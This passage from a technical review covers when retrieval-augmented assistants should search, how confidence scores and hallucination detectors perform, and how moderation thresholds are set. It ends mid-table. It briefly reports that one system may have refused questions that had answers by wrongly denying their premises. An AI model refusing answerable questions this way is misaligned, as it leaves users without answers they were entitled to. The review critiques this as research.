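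These rates also limit how much any search rule could help. With a perfect rule, the model would get every question right that it can answer either with or without documents. Its accuracy would equal the unaided accuracy plus the rescue rate, or equivalently the accuracy with documents plus the harm rate. A perfect rule would therefore beat the better of "always search" and "never search" by the smaller of the two rates. With pool passages on Natural Questions, that gain is 2.1 points, so a developer might as well search every time. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, it is 13.2 points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger one.

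### Rationing, avoiding harm and choosing depth

Many studies compare an adaptive system with one that always fetches five or more passages. Dong and colleagues set a harder test by comparing an adaptive policy with the best simple policy under the same cap on the average number of passages per question. A simple policy ignores the question, for example by fetching one passage every time or one passage for a random half of the questions. The adaptive policy, or gate, first had the model answer unaided and used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. It could then fetch zero, one or five passages.

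One of the three ways a gate can beat a simple policy is by rationing a small budget. With a cap averaging half a passage per question, the gate was ahead in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. The largest gain was on TriviaQA with pool passages, where accuracy is about 66% when one passage is fetched for a random half of the questions and about 73% when one is fetched for the lowest-confidence half.

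Another purpose of the gate is to avoid harm by leaving confident answers alone. This is the only one of the three that can justify skipping a search when searches are free. With a cap of two passages, the gate gained 5.1 points for the smaller model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, and it skipped the search for 61% of the questions. The larger model gained only 1.0 point on the same questions, where the best simple policy was never to search. On Natural Questions, the larger model seemed to gain 3.5 points under a test that accepts any answer containing the right words, but the gain shrank to 0.6 when the answer had to match the reference exactly. This model writes longer answers when it has passages to read, and longer answers are more likely to pass the looser test.

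The last possible gain comes from choosing how many passages to read, and confidence was nearly useless for this. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence separated answers the passage corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to guessing. The search engine's similarity scores did better at this step on two of the three pools, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61, but they are available only after a search, so an assistant can't use them to avoid one. With pool passages, reading two or three every time was as good as the gate or up to 2.1 points better.

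Recalibration changed none of these results. On Natural Questions, it cut the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.646 to 0.031 but changed no decisions. Dong and colleagues chose each threshold by its results on other labelled questions, so when recalibration changed the scale of the scores, the threshold moved with them.

### The cost of the first unaided answer

To measure its confidence, the model first has to answer every question without search, even those that the assistant then sends to search. For the smaller model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, this first answer took 107 milliseconds on average, while searching and answering with one passage took 132 milliseconds. Generating tokens takes most of the time, so leaving out the passage saves little time.

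If the first answer takes time A, a search followed by an answer takes time R, and the gate skips a share s of searches, the gate takes A + (1 − s)R per question. Searching every time takes R. The gate is faster only if

$$s > \frac{A}{R}$$

which here is 107/132, or 81%. The break-even share ranged from 73% to 96% across the seven settings, and from 39% to 67% when the alternative was reading five passages.

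Dong and colleagues then gave the simple policies as much time as the gate. On TriviaQA with pool passages, the 7.5-point gain from rationing became a 6.1-point loss. The gate stayed ahead in three settings, all with Wikipedia, where it skipped at least 60% of searches at a cap of two passages. The system they timed handled one question at a time and searched an index in GPU memory in 18 milliseconds. A web search is usually slower, so skipping one would save more time.

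A developer can label a sample of questions to test whether a gate is worthwhile, but a small sample may mislead. Dong and colleagues simulated pilots with 400 labelled questions. In each, a rule chose the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy. For the smaller model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the chosen policy lost more than a point of accuracy on the remaining questions in 56% of the simulations. A more cautious version of the rule reduced this to 10%.

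### The expected benefit of another search

A confidence score estimates whether the current answer is right, but the decision to search depends on how much a search would change that. Let p be the probability that the current answer is right, r the chance that a search would correct it if it is wrong, and h the chance that a search would spoil it if it is right. The expected gain in accuracy is

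$$(1-p)\,r - p\,h$$

and a search is worthwhile if the value of that gain exceeds its cost. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, state the same condition in general form: search when the expected improvement is greater than the cost.

If r and h were the same for every question, the gain would fall steadily as p rose, and a threshold on confidence would be all that an assistant needed. But they vary. Suppose an assistant has calibrated confidence scores for its answers to three questions about *Titanic*:

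| Question | p | r | h | Gain from a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who played an uncredited extra? | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| How long is the film? | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.02 | +0.26 |
| What are the exact words of a line that websites often misquote? | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the assistant searches for the extra's name, which is probably not online, and for the misquoted line, where searching is more likely to do harm than good. It doesn't search for the running time, which any film database would list. Although the scores are perfectly calibrated, the assistant makes the wrong decision about the line and the running time, and gains almost nothing by searching for the extra's name.

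Even if r and h didn't vary between questions, the right threshold would depend on the search engine. If we ignore the time and expense of searching, the gain is positive when p is below r/(r + h). In the tests by Dong and colleagues, five Wikipedia passages corrected about 29% of the larger model's wrong answers on TriviaQA and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, which gives a threshold of about 0.55. Pool passages corrected about 73% of the smaller model's wrong answers and spoiled about 7% of its right ones, for a threshold of about 0.91.

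### Recalibrated confidence and repeated searches

An assistant that can search several times has to decide after each search whether to search again. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested how recalibration affects such a system. Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B answered 2,457 questions that require combining several facts, 1,852 from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue. Each model answered unaided and then again after each of three rounds of evidence, stating its confidence every time. Chhikara stored the answers and replayed them under a rule that gave an answer if its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise fetched the next round. If confidence was still below 0.7 after the third round, the system withheld the answer.

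The replay used either the stated confidence or a version recalibrated by isotonic regression on unaided answers to other questions. The answers and evidence were the same in both cases, so only the scores could change the outcome. The table shows two of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the result of always fetching all three rounds. Overall accuracy counts a withheld answer as a failure.

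| Model and questions | Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of answers given | Coverage | Searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | Stated confidence | 15.9% | 15.9% | 99.7% | 0.26 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | Recalibrated | 3.3% | 45.5% | 7.3% | 2.92 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | Always three | 54.9% | 54.9% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | Stated confidence | 60.9% | 60.9% | 99.9% | 0.42 |
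| Qwen, HotpotQA | Recalibrated | 75.9% | 79.9% | 95.0% | 1.40 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | Always three | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 3.00 |

Recalibration raised the accuracy of the answers given in all six combinations, by 16 to 41 points. Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA but fell by 3 to 17 points on MuSiQue. For Mistral on MuSiQue, the accuracy of the answers given almost tripled, but the system answered only 7.3% of the questions after recalibration, and overall accuracy fell from 15.9% to 3.3%.

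That drop is tolerable if errors do serious harm. The system gave about 84 wrong answers per 100 questions with the stated confidence and 4 after recalibration. But the recalibrated system wasted most of its retrieval, because it fetched almost as much evidence as it could and then withheld nearly every answer, even though 54.9% of Mistral's answers were right after three rounds.

This is partly because the calibrator went out of date during the search. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for both datasets together, in percentage points, before and after recalibration.

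| Rounds of evidence | Mistral | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| 2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| 3 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

Before any search, Mistral's stated confidence was far too high, so the calibrator learned to reduce it sharply. After three rounds of search, the answers were right much more often, but the calibrator still made the same reduction. For all three models, the recalibrated scores were then worse than the stated ones. Chhikara recommends fitting calibrators to the stage of the search or refitting them regularly on answers from later stages. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI agents that forecast events, also suggests calibrating after retrieval. Search helped those agents with questions about economics and sport, but it often made no difference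 or did harm in politics, science and technology.

Chhikara deliberately kept the threshold at 0.7, which is why recalibration had a large effect here but none in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Chhikara advises developers to choose the threshold on separate labelled questions, based on how harmful errors are and how burdensome searches are.

Most of Qwen's 15-point improvement on HotpotQA after recalibration came from searching more often, which doesn't require a confidence score. With its stated confidence, Qwen averaged 0.42 searches per question and got 60.9% right. Searching once for a random 42% of the questions would have given about 55%, so the confidence did help decide when to search. After recalibration, Qwen averaged 1.40 searches per question and got 75.9% right. Randomly choosing between one and three searches for each question, with the same average, would have given about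 74%.

The HotpotQA results also show why judging searches one at a time can be a mistake. Mistral's accuracy was 66.6% after the first round of evidence, 66.4% after the second and 83.0% after the third. A rule that stopped as soon as a search brought no improvement would have missed the gain from the third. Over all rounds and models, another round corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of cases and made a right one wrong in 3.6%. A live search engine would probably do worse, because Chhikara built the evidence from passages known to contain the answer, mixed with distractors.

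### Specialist questions

Confidence may give the least guidance in the fields a model knows least. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Qwen2.5-32B on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three medical tests. The last column of the table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the model answered without retrieval.

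| Test | Unaided | Always searching | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Search was most useful on the specialist questions, where confidence scores performed no better than chance. Five ways of measuring confidence had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.52 on a sample of 200 of these questions, and five attempts to correct the scores reached at most 0.507 on the full set. She et al. conclude that medical assistants should search by default unless someone has tested their confidence scores in the relevant field.

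The advice is sound, but the result for Qwen2.5-32B is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. The specialist questions have ten options, so guessing alone gets 10% right. Most of the model's right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no confidence score can identify. Search also turned only 13 of the 500 answers from right to wrong, so even a perfect rule for when to search would have beaten constant searching by 2.6 points.

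Results from larger models are stronger evidence because these models did far better than guessing. She and colleagues asked five of them to rate their certainty on 200 questions from each test. On the specialist questions, Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% right with an AUROC of 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41.0% right with an AUROC of 0.408, so its confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong. The other three had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, stated certainty was also a poor guide to correctness on the easier tests, but they made so few errors there that the figures are imprecise.

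### Why some studies report larger gains

Guo and colleagues report much better results from trained confidence. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five datasets, with at most one search after the first answer. The untrained model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Questions searched | Exact-match accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model, never searching | 0% | 25.9% |
| Untrained model, always searching | 100% | 28.4% |
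| Untrained model, stated confidence | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| FLARE | 99.0% | 20.8% |
| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |

The model with trained confidence scored 13 points higher than constant searching, with fewer than half the searches. But the training may have improved its answers as well as its decisions about when to search, and the baselines don't separate the two effects. On MuSiQue, the untrained model got 5.6% right without searching and 9.8% right when it always searched. A perfect rule for choosing between those answers could reach at most 15.4%, the sum of the two, but the model with trained confidence scored 21.8%. Better timing alone can't explain that score, so the answers must have improved too. Some of the improvement may only be in format. In a separate test of the marker, training raised the share of responses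 that ended with a clear answer line from 59% to almost 100%, which makes an exact match easier to achieve.

To measure the value of the confidence score itself, Guo and colleagues would have to compare the trained model with the same model searching every time, and with the same model searching on a random 48% of questions. Their table includes neither comparison. The results are good evidence for the whole trained system, but they don't contradict the small gains that Dong and colleagues found by changing only the decision to search.

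Chen and colleagues also changed both when the system searches and how it searches. Their system searches when the model's token probabilities are low. It runs one search with the question and another with a passage that the model writes, then keeps the documents that match both. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 37.9% while searching on 92% of questions. Accuracy was almost the same, 37.8%, when the system searched on only 84%, so the gain probably came from better documents. With the 72-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, skipping more searches seems to have helped. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.2% when the system searched on 54% of questions instead of 71%, presumably because the larger model already knew many of the answers.

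Sah and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, without any special training, for an answer and a confidence, and searched when the confidence was below a threshold chosen for each model. On 3,000 questions from six datasets, searching this way gave an average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, of 0.483. Always searching scored 0.467, and a random baseline that searched on the same number of questions scored 0.459.

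Even this comparison is slightly unfair to the baselines. GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions, so its results should have nearly matched those of constant searching. Yet it gained 0.016 on average, as much as the three models together. On one dataset it searched on every question and still gained 0.015. Something other than the choice of questions must have caused those gains, perhaps the extra model call or differences between prompts. The random baseline has the same problem, because Sah and colleagues built it from the stored answers of the systems that always or never searched.

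In a cleaner test, which compared those stored answers directly, low confidence predicted which questions would benefit from a search with an AUROC of 0.628. That is close to the lower end of what Dong and colleagues found for the first passage, even though the models are newer and state their confidence in words. The scores were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.43 and 0.53. The system fetched 20.4% fewer passages than one that always searches, but it used 28.2% more tokens because it had to answer every question once before deciding whether to search.

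## How can an answer be checked against documents that may be wrong?

An assistant usually treats the documents it fetches as correct. Suppose someone asks which film has earned the most money worldwide, and the search returns a page from 2005 that names *Titanic*, which *Avatar* overtook in 2010. The answer "*Titanic*" would be faithful to the page but no longer true. A faithfulness check will pass it, and a factuality check can reject it only by using information from another source.

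### Estimating truth as well as faithfulness

Fadeeva and colleagues look for that information in what the language model learned in training. Their detector, FRANQ, which appeared in the Findings of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, splits the probability that a claim is true into two cases:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful}) \, P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful}) \, P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

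AlignScore, a small model that compares a claim with a text, estimates the probability that the claim is faithful to the documents. An unfaithful claim must have come from the language model's memory, so FRANQ removes the documents from the input and computes how probable the claim's words are without them. For a faithful claim, it computes the probability with the documents in place. These estimators are for long answers; for short ones, FRANQ measures agreement among repeated samples, using semantic entropy for faithful answers and a related measure for unfaithful ones. It then converts the two truth scores into probabilities with isotonic regression, fitting one curve on faithful claims and another on unfaithful ones.

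The table applies the formula to two claims, with invented estimates. The 2005 page supports the second claim but doesn't mention Céline Dion.

| Claim | Faithful | True if faithful | True if unfaithful | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Céline Dion sang the theme song of *Titanic* | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *Titanic* has earned more than any other film | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

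FRANQ accepts the true claim about the song, which a faithfulness check alone would have scored at 0.05. But it also accepts the outdated claim, because a model assigns words a higher probability when they appear on the page it was given. If the estimate for faithful claims were made without the page and dropped to 0.20, the outdated claim would score about 0.2.

Fadeeva and colleagues made a similar change to FRANQ for a test on false documents, scoring faithful answers by the model's probabilities without the documents. GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages for four sets of short questions, adding plausible errors such as altered dates and names. The researchers then measured how well each score identified answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is as good as random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore, which measures faithfulness, got −0.03, so it was no better than random at identifying wrong answers.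 FRANQ got 0.48 and plain semantic entropy got 0.45.

The researchers testing FRANQ knew that many passages were false and chose the estimator accordingly, an advantage that a live system lacks. Checking an answer against the model's memory also helps only when that memory is more reliable than the retrieved document. If the document describes an event from after the model's training, the check may reject a correct answer, and such events are a main reason for retrieving documents.

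With ordinary documents, FRANQ was usually slightly better than the best alternative. The table uses the same scale. The long answers are to the 76 questions described in the first section, and the short answers are to 1,000 test questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

| Model | Long: FRANQ | Long: best other | Short: FRANQ | Short: best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
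| Llama 3B | 0.223 | 0.207 | 0.541 | 0.525 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.354 | 0.258 | 0.477 | 0.464 |
| Llama 8B | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| Gemma (4B long, 12B short) | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.283 | 0.301 |

The comparison is stricter than it looks, because the best alternative was a different method for nearly every model and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to pick. But the results for long answers are imprecise. The test sets for Llama 8B and Gemma hold 500 claims each, of which only about 25 to 30 are false. In a sample of 100 claims from Llama 3B, 9% of the final labels were wrong, more than the share of claims that were false.

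The tests also show that a faithfulness score can be badly calibrated as a probability of truth. AlignScore had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 when "correct" meant faithful to the passages. On Llama 3B's long answers, its ECE was 0.40 when "correct" meant true, compared with 0.03 for FRANQ.

### How documents should change a model's confidence

Reading documents also changes a model's uncertainty, but not always in the right direction. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how uncertainty should change. Each compares the model's answer without documents to its answer with them. The last column shows how often semantic entropy moved in the required direction for Llama2-chat on PopQA, with documents from an ordinary search.

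| Answer after reading | Documents | Uncertainty should | Cases where it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Support it | Fall | 72% |
| Same | Contradict it | Rise | 32% |
| Different | Support the new answer, contradict the old | Fall | 94% |
| Different | Support the old answer, contradict the new | Rise | 29% |
| Same | Irrelevant | Stay about the same | Not measured |

Semantic entropy fell in most cases whatever the documents contained, which probably explains why it did well where uncertainty should fall and badly where it should rise. Other methods had the same problem, including one that roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral-7B on PopQA, that count averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with either a relevant document or a deliberately irrelevant one. Agreement among the ten samples may therefore show only that the model was given a document.

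Llama2-chat's results suggest that the false confidence comes from questions where an irrelevant document changes the answer, which is where more confidence is least justified. Over all PopQA questions, an irrelevant document lowered semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37. On the questions where the answer stayed the same, entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32, so the overall fall must have come from the questions where the answer changed.

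Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty by

$$1.20 - (0.05\,E + 0.05\,R_1 + 0.90\,R_2)$$

where E is the degree to which the two answers agree, R₁ is how well the documents support the old answer, and R₂ is how well they support the new one. All three run from 0 to 1. With MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, supplying the support scores, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA and from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions.

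Nearly all the weight is on R₂, so the correction mostly checks whether the answer is faithful to the documents. The axioms assume that the documents are correct and don't contradict one another. Suppose the model answers "*Avatar*" from memory and switches to "*Titanic*" after reading the 2005 page. The page supports the new answer and not the old one, so E and R₁ are 0 and R₂ is 1. The multiplier is then 0.30, so the correction removes 70% of the model's uncertainty about a wrong answer. The correction does improve AUROC, but the gains come from questions where the retrieved text is mostly reliable.

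### Insufficient evidence and false premises

Documents can also be accurate and still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Given the definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult cases as sufficient or insufficient.

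The 2005 page is sufficient for the question about films because the answer only has to be plausible, not true. If the search also returned a newer page that named *Avatar*, the two pages would conflict and count as insufficient unless something, such as their dates, showed which to believe. Fetching several pages from different years can therefore help this check detect an outdated one.

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but all the models they tested also gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents were insufficient.

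Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient would be too strict, because the large models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model already knew the answer, and sometimes it needed only one fact from the documents. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, using both signals raised its accuracy by more than 5 points compared with using confidence alone. The classifier did not help Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18% of the time.

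Some questions have no right answer because they assume something false. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, ran into this with a multi-stage system built on Llama 3.1 8B. The system works as follows:

1. The model answers from memory and rates its confidence in the answer's claims. If the rating reaches a threshold, such as 70 out of 100, the user gets this answer.
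2. Otherwise, the system searches trusted sources for the subject, discards irrelevant documents and writes a new answer.
3. It splits the new answer into claims and scores how well the documents support them. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the new answer.
4. If not, it repeats the process with a general web search. If that fails too, it apologises and gives no answer.

Someone asked this system about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup. It found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed the second title, although 2022 was his first. The documents supported the claim that Messi had won a World Cup, but the system did not check whether it was his second. Haque and colleagues call this false-premise overclaiming.

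Gemma3 27B judged the system's answers better than the model's unaided ones on 62% of 586 questions and worse on 11%. False-premise overclaiming played a part in about 14 of the 65 losses. In about 12 others, the system rightly denied the premise but at such length that the judge preferred a plain "No". Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching, but haven't tested this. Such a check could easily become too strict. They count 116 (77%) of the system's 150 answers on FreshQA, a set of questions about current events, as correct denials, yet only 39% of those questions have a false or unresolved premise. Some of the denials may have been refusals to answer questions that had answers.

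### What systems do with the score

When an answer scores low, Haque's system rewrites it, and abstains if the rewriting fails. Other systems block the answer, show it with a warning or attach citations. Citations are more useful when documents may be outdated, because a reader who follows the link can see that the page is from 2005. The other responses depend on a score calculated as if the page were correct.

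The contextual grounding check from AWS, described in the first section, can either replace a low-scoring response with a prepared message or let it through and return the result of the check. The customer chooses between these options and can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 0.99. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the result includes the score, the threshold and the action taken, so a developer can use it to add a warning or start a new search.

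AWS calls a threshold of 0.7 a reasonable starting point for conversational uses in the newer of its two tiers, but it doesn't describe 0.7 as a 70% chance that the response is grounded, let alone true. The meaning of the score also depends on the tier. In the older one, any information that isn't in the source lowers the score, even a reasonable inference or a friendly phrase like "Happy to help!", so a response could lose points without containing a factual error. If a customer supplies several sources, the service combines them before checking, so the score doesn't show whether the support came from an old page or a new one.

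*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) describes a detector that does return calibrated probabilities. It runs two entailment models over the source and the response, adds simple features such as text length and word overlap, and passes the results to a small classifier trained on labelled examples. The classifier outputs the probability of a hallucination, which the table below converts to confidence. Goswami and Kurra tested the detector on HaluEval, a benchmark in which about half of the responses contain hallucinations, and chose a separate threshold for each task.

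| Task | Flags if confidence is below about | Hallucinations caught | Flags that are right | Same, after withholding about 10% of verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 0.62 | 85% | 71% | 80% |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 97% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Dialogue | 0.58 | 78% | 71% | 78% |

In the last column, the detector gives no verdict on the cases it is least sure about, which a system could send to a person. The ECE was between 0.005 and 0.013, although Goswami and Kurra appear to have measured it on the same predictions they used to fit the calibrator. The figures for summaries imply a false alarm rate of about 34%, so if 5% of summaries contained hallucinations, only about 12% of the flagged summaries would contain one.

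The question-answering result is surprisingly good, given how many false alarms Sinha's detectors raised on HaluEval. HALT-RAG had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the benchmark, and its classifier could have learned regular differences between the benchmark's true and false answers, such as their length. Goswami and Kurra acknowledge that they tested only with clean, relevant sources, not the noisy results of a real search.

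### Guarantees that depend on the retriever

Conformal thresholds can guarantee a catch rate without calibrated scores. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) applies them to retrieved passages, to try to limit the model to passages that probably come from the document containing the reference answer. For each question, a keyword search returns ten scored passages. The researchers use questions with known sources to find the score that 90% of passages from the right document reach. For new questions, the system discards every passage that scores below this threshold.

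If the guarantee carries over, about 90% of new questions should keep at least one passage. The table shows how many did. It also shows the share of Llama 3's answers, with and without the filter, that GPT-3.5 judged consistent.

| Dataset | Questions that keep a passage | Consistent answers, no filter | Consistent answers, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 97.9% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
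| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| eManual | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

The guarantee failed on the financial questions because the search often left the right passage out of the top ten. A passage the search misses has no score, so it doesn't affect how the threshold is set, and no threshold can admit it. If the right passage is among the top ten for 70% of questions and the threshold admits 90% of those, the model sees it for only 63% of questions. Filtering also made the answers worse on these datasets, because high scores no longer indicated the right source and the filter removed useful text.

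A better search can distort the numbers in the opposite direction. When Geissler and colleagues reordered the search results with a second model, the top ten contained more right passages and fewer wrong ones, and the share of questions that kept a passage rose above the target. They recommend measuring this share on labelled questions for each combination of search engine and document collection before relying on the guarantee.

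Their paper also overstates what the guarantee covers. It gives 90% as the probability that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source. The procedure actually ensures that a passage from the right source has a 90% chance of scoring above the threshold. A filter that admitted every passage would also meet that condition. The guarantee doesn't cover whether a passage is true, so even one from the right source can be outdated.

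### Training confidence into the model

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to answer from documents only when it is likely to be right, whereas the methods so far check an answer after the model has written it. Confidence, c, is the average probability of the answer's tokens. In training, the reward is 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −1 − 0.5c² for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore receives about −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and about −1.05 at 0.3.

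During training, the model responds to each question several times, and the reward for saying "I don't know" depends on how often its answers to that question are right. If it answers six times and one answer is right, there is a 94% probability that its true accuracy on that question is below one half, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (2 × 0.94 − 1), or about 0.44. If five of the six answers are right, abstaining earns about −0.44. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer.

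Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and gave them five Wikipedia passages per question. They compared CalibraRL with TruthRL, an earlier method that always rewards a right answer with 1, abstaining with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. The table shows two of the six combinations of model and dataset. Coverage and the share of all questions answered correctly are calculated from the published results.

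| Model and questions | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Right answers, of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Natural Questions | TruthRL | 53% | 63.5% | 34% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | CalibraRL | 39% | 68.7% | 27% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | TruthRL | 79% | 75.6% | 60% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | CalibraRL | 79% | 80.4% | 63% |

For Llama on Natural Questions, CalibraRL's answers were more accurate mainly because it answered fewer questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two methods are equally good there, and CalibraRL is better only if wrong answers do more harm than that. For Qwen on TriviaQA, CalibraRL was more accurate while answering the same share of questions, which is a clear improvement.

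The trained models were still overconfident, although the ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.318 to 0.193 for Llama and from 0.444 to 0.266 for Qwen. The confidence term in the reward contributed only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Llama's average accuracy over three datasets was 68.7% with the term and 67.3% without it, compared with 64.6% for TruthRL.

With CalibraRL, the model also decides for itself when to abstain. It is instructed to answer only when confident, but it isn't given a numerical threshold. A developer who wants fewer errors can't raise the threshold, as they could with a separate confidence score, unless they read the token probabilities and add their own. The training also may not work for other kinds of questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on TriviaQA and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the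 model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

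## How do moderation systems decide which posts go to a person?

Moderation software usually removes or labels posts with a high score, leaves up posts with a low score, and refers those in between to a person. It refers doubtful posts because it has no neutral option. An assistant can decline to answer when it is unsure, but leaving a doubtful post up is also a decision.

The cost reasoning from the third section gives both thresholds. Let h be the probability that a post breaks the rules, m the cost of leaving up a post that does, a the cost of removing one that doesn't, and r the cost of a review. Leaving the post up costs hm on average and removing it costs (1 − h)a. A review by a reliable person is worthwhile when both of these exceed r, which means

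$$\frac{r}{m} < h < 1 - \frac{r}{a}$$

Suppose a harmful post left up costs $10, a wrongful removal costs $5 and a review costs $0.50. The software should then leave up posts that score below 0.05, remove those above 0.90 and send the rest to a person. If a review costs $3.33 or more, no post is worth sending.

Some systems refer posts by the model's confidence in its own verdict, which is h when it flags a post and 1 − h when it doesn't. If they refer every verdict with a confidence below 0.9, reviewers get the posts that score between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule treats the two kinds of error as equally harmful. With the costs above, a post that scores 0.07 is worth reviewing, but the rule would leave it up without review. If reviewers are short of time, they should start with posts that score about 0.33 rather than 0.5, because the expected harm from the better of the two automatic actions is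 highest there.

### Harmful, false or against the rules

In these formulas, h is the probability that a post breaks a rule. A violence score is not that probability, because a platform may allow some violent posts, such as news photos of war.

A platform can't decide what to do with a post just from knowing that a claim in it is false, either. Someone who posts that Brad Pitt starred in *Titanic* is wrong, but few platforms would have a rule against it. A false sentence can also be a joke, a line from a story or a quotation that the writer then corrects. Platforms can also do something milder than removing a post, such as attaching a correction, as X does with Community Notes.

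A post can be true and still break the rules. For example, a film forum may ban an accurate comment revealing that DiCaprio's character dies, because it is a spoiler. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, point out that whether a post breaks the rules depends on the policy, the community and the context. Their tests include Reddit rules on spoilers, reposts, self-promotion and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), all of which a true post can break.

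The probability that a post is false usually overstates the probability that it breaks a rule, even when the rule covers only false claims. Suppose a platform bans false voting information unless it is obviously a joke. A fact-checker gives a 0.95 probability that a post has the wrong election date, and there is a 0.4 probability that such a post is not obviously a joke. The probability of a breach is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If the platform leaves up posts below 0.05, removes posts above 0.90 and sends the rest to a person, this post should go to a person, but a system that used the fact-checker's score directly would remove it.

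### Models that make opposite errors

*Safety-Flag* tests ten models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. Roughly half of the items are harmful. Each model either flags an item or does not, and its confidence score is the probability it assigns to that decision. The table shows the six general-purpose models. The last two columns show the results if people reviewed the half of the items with the lowest confidence and made no mistakes.

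| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts in the unreviewed half | Share of errors that reviewers catch |
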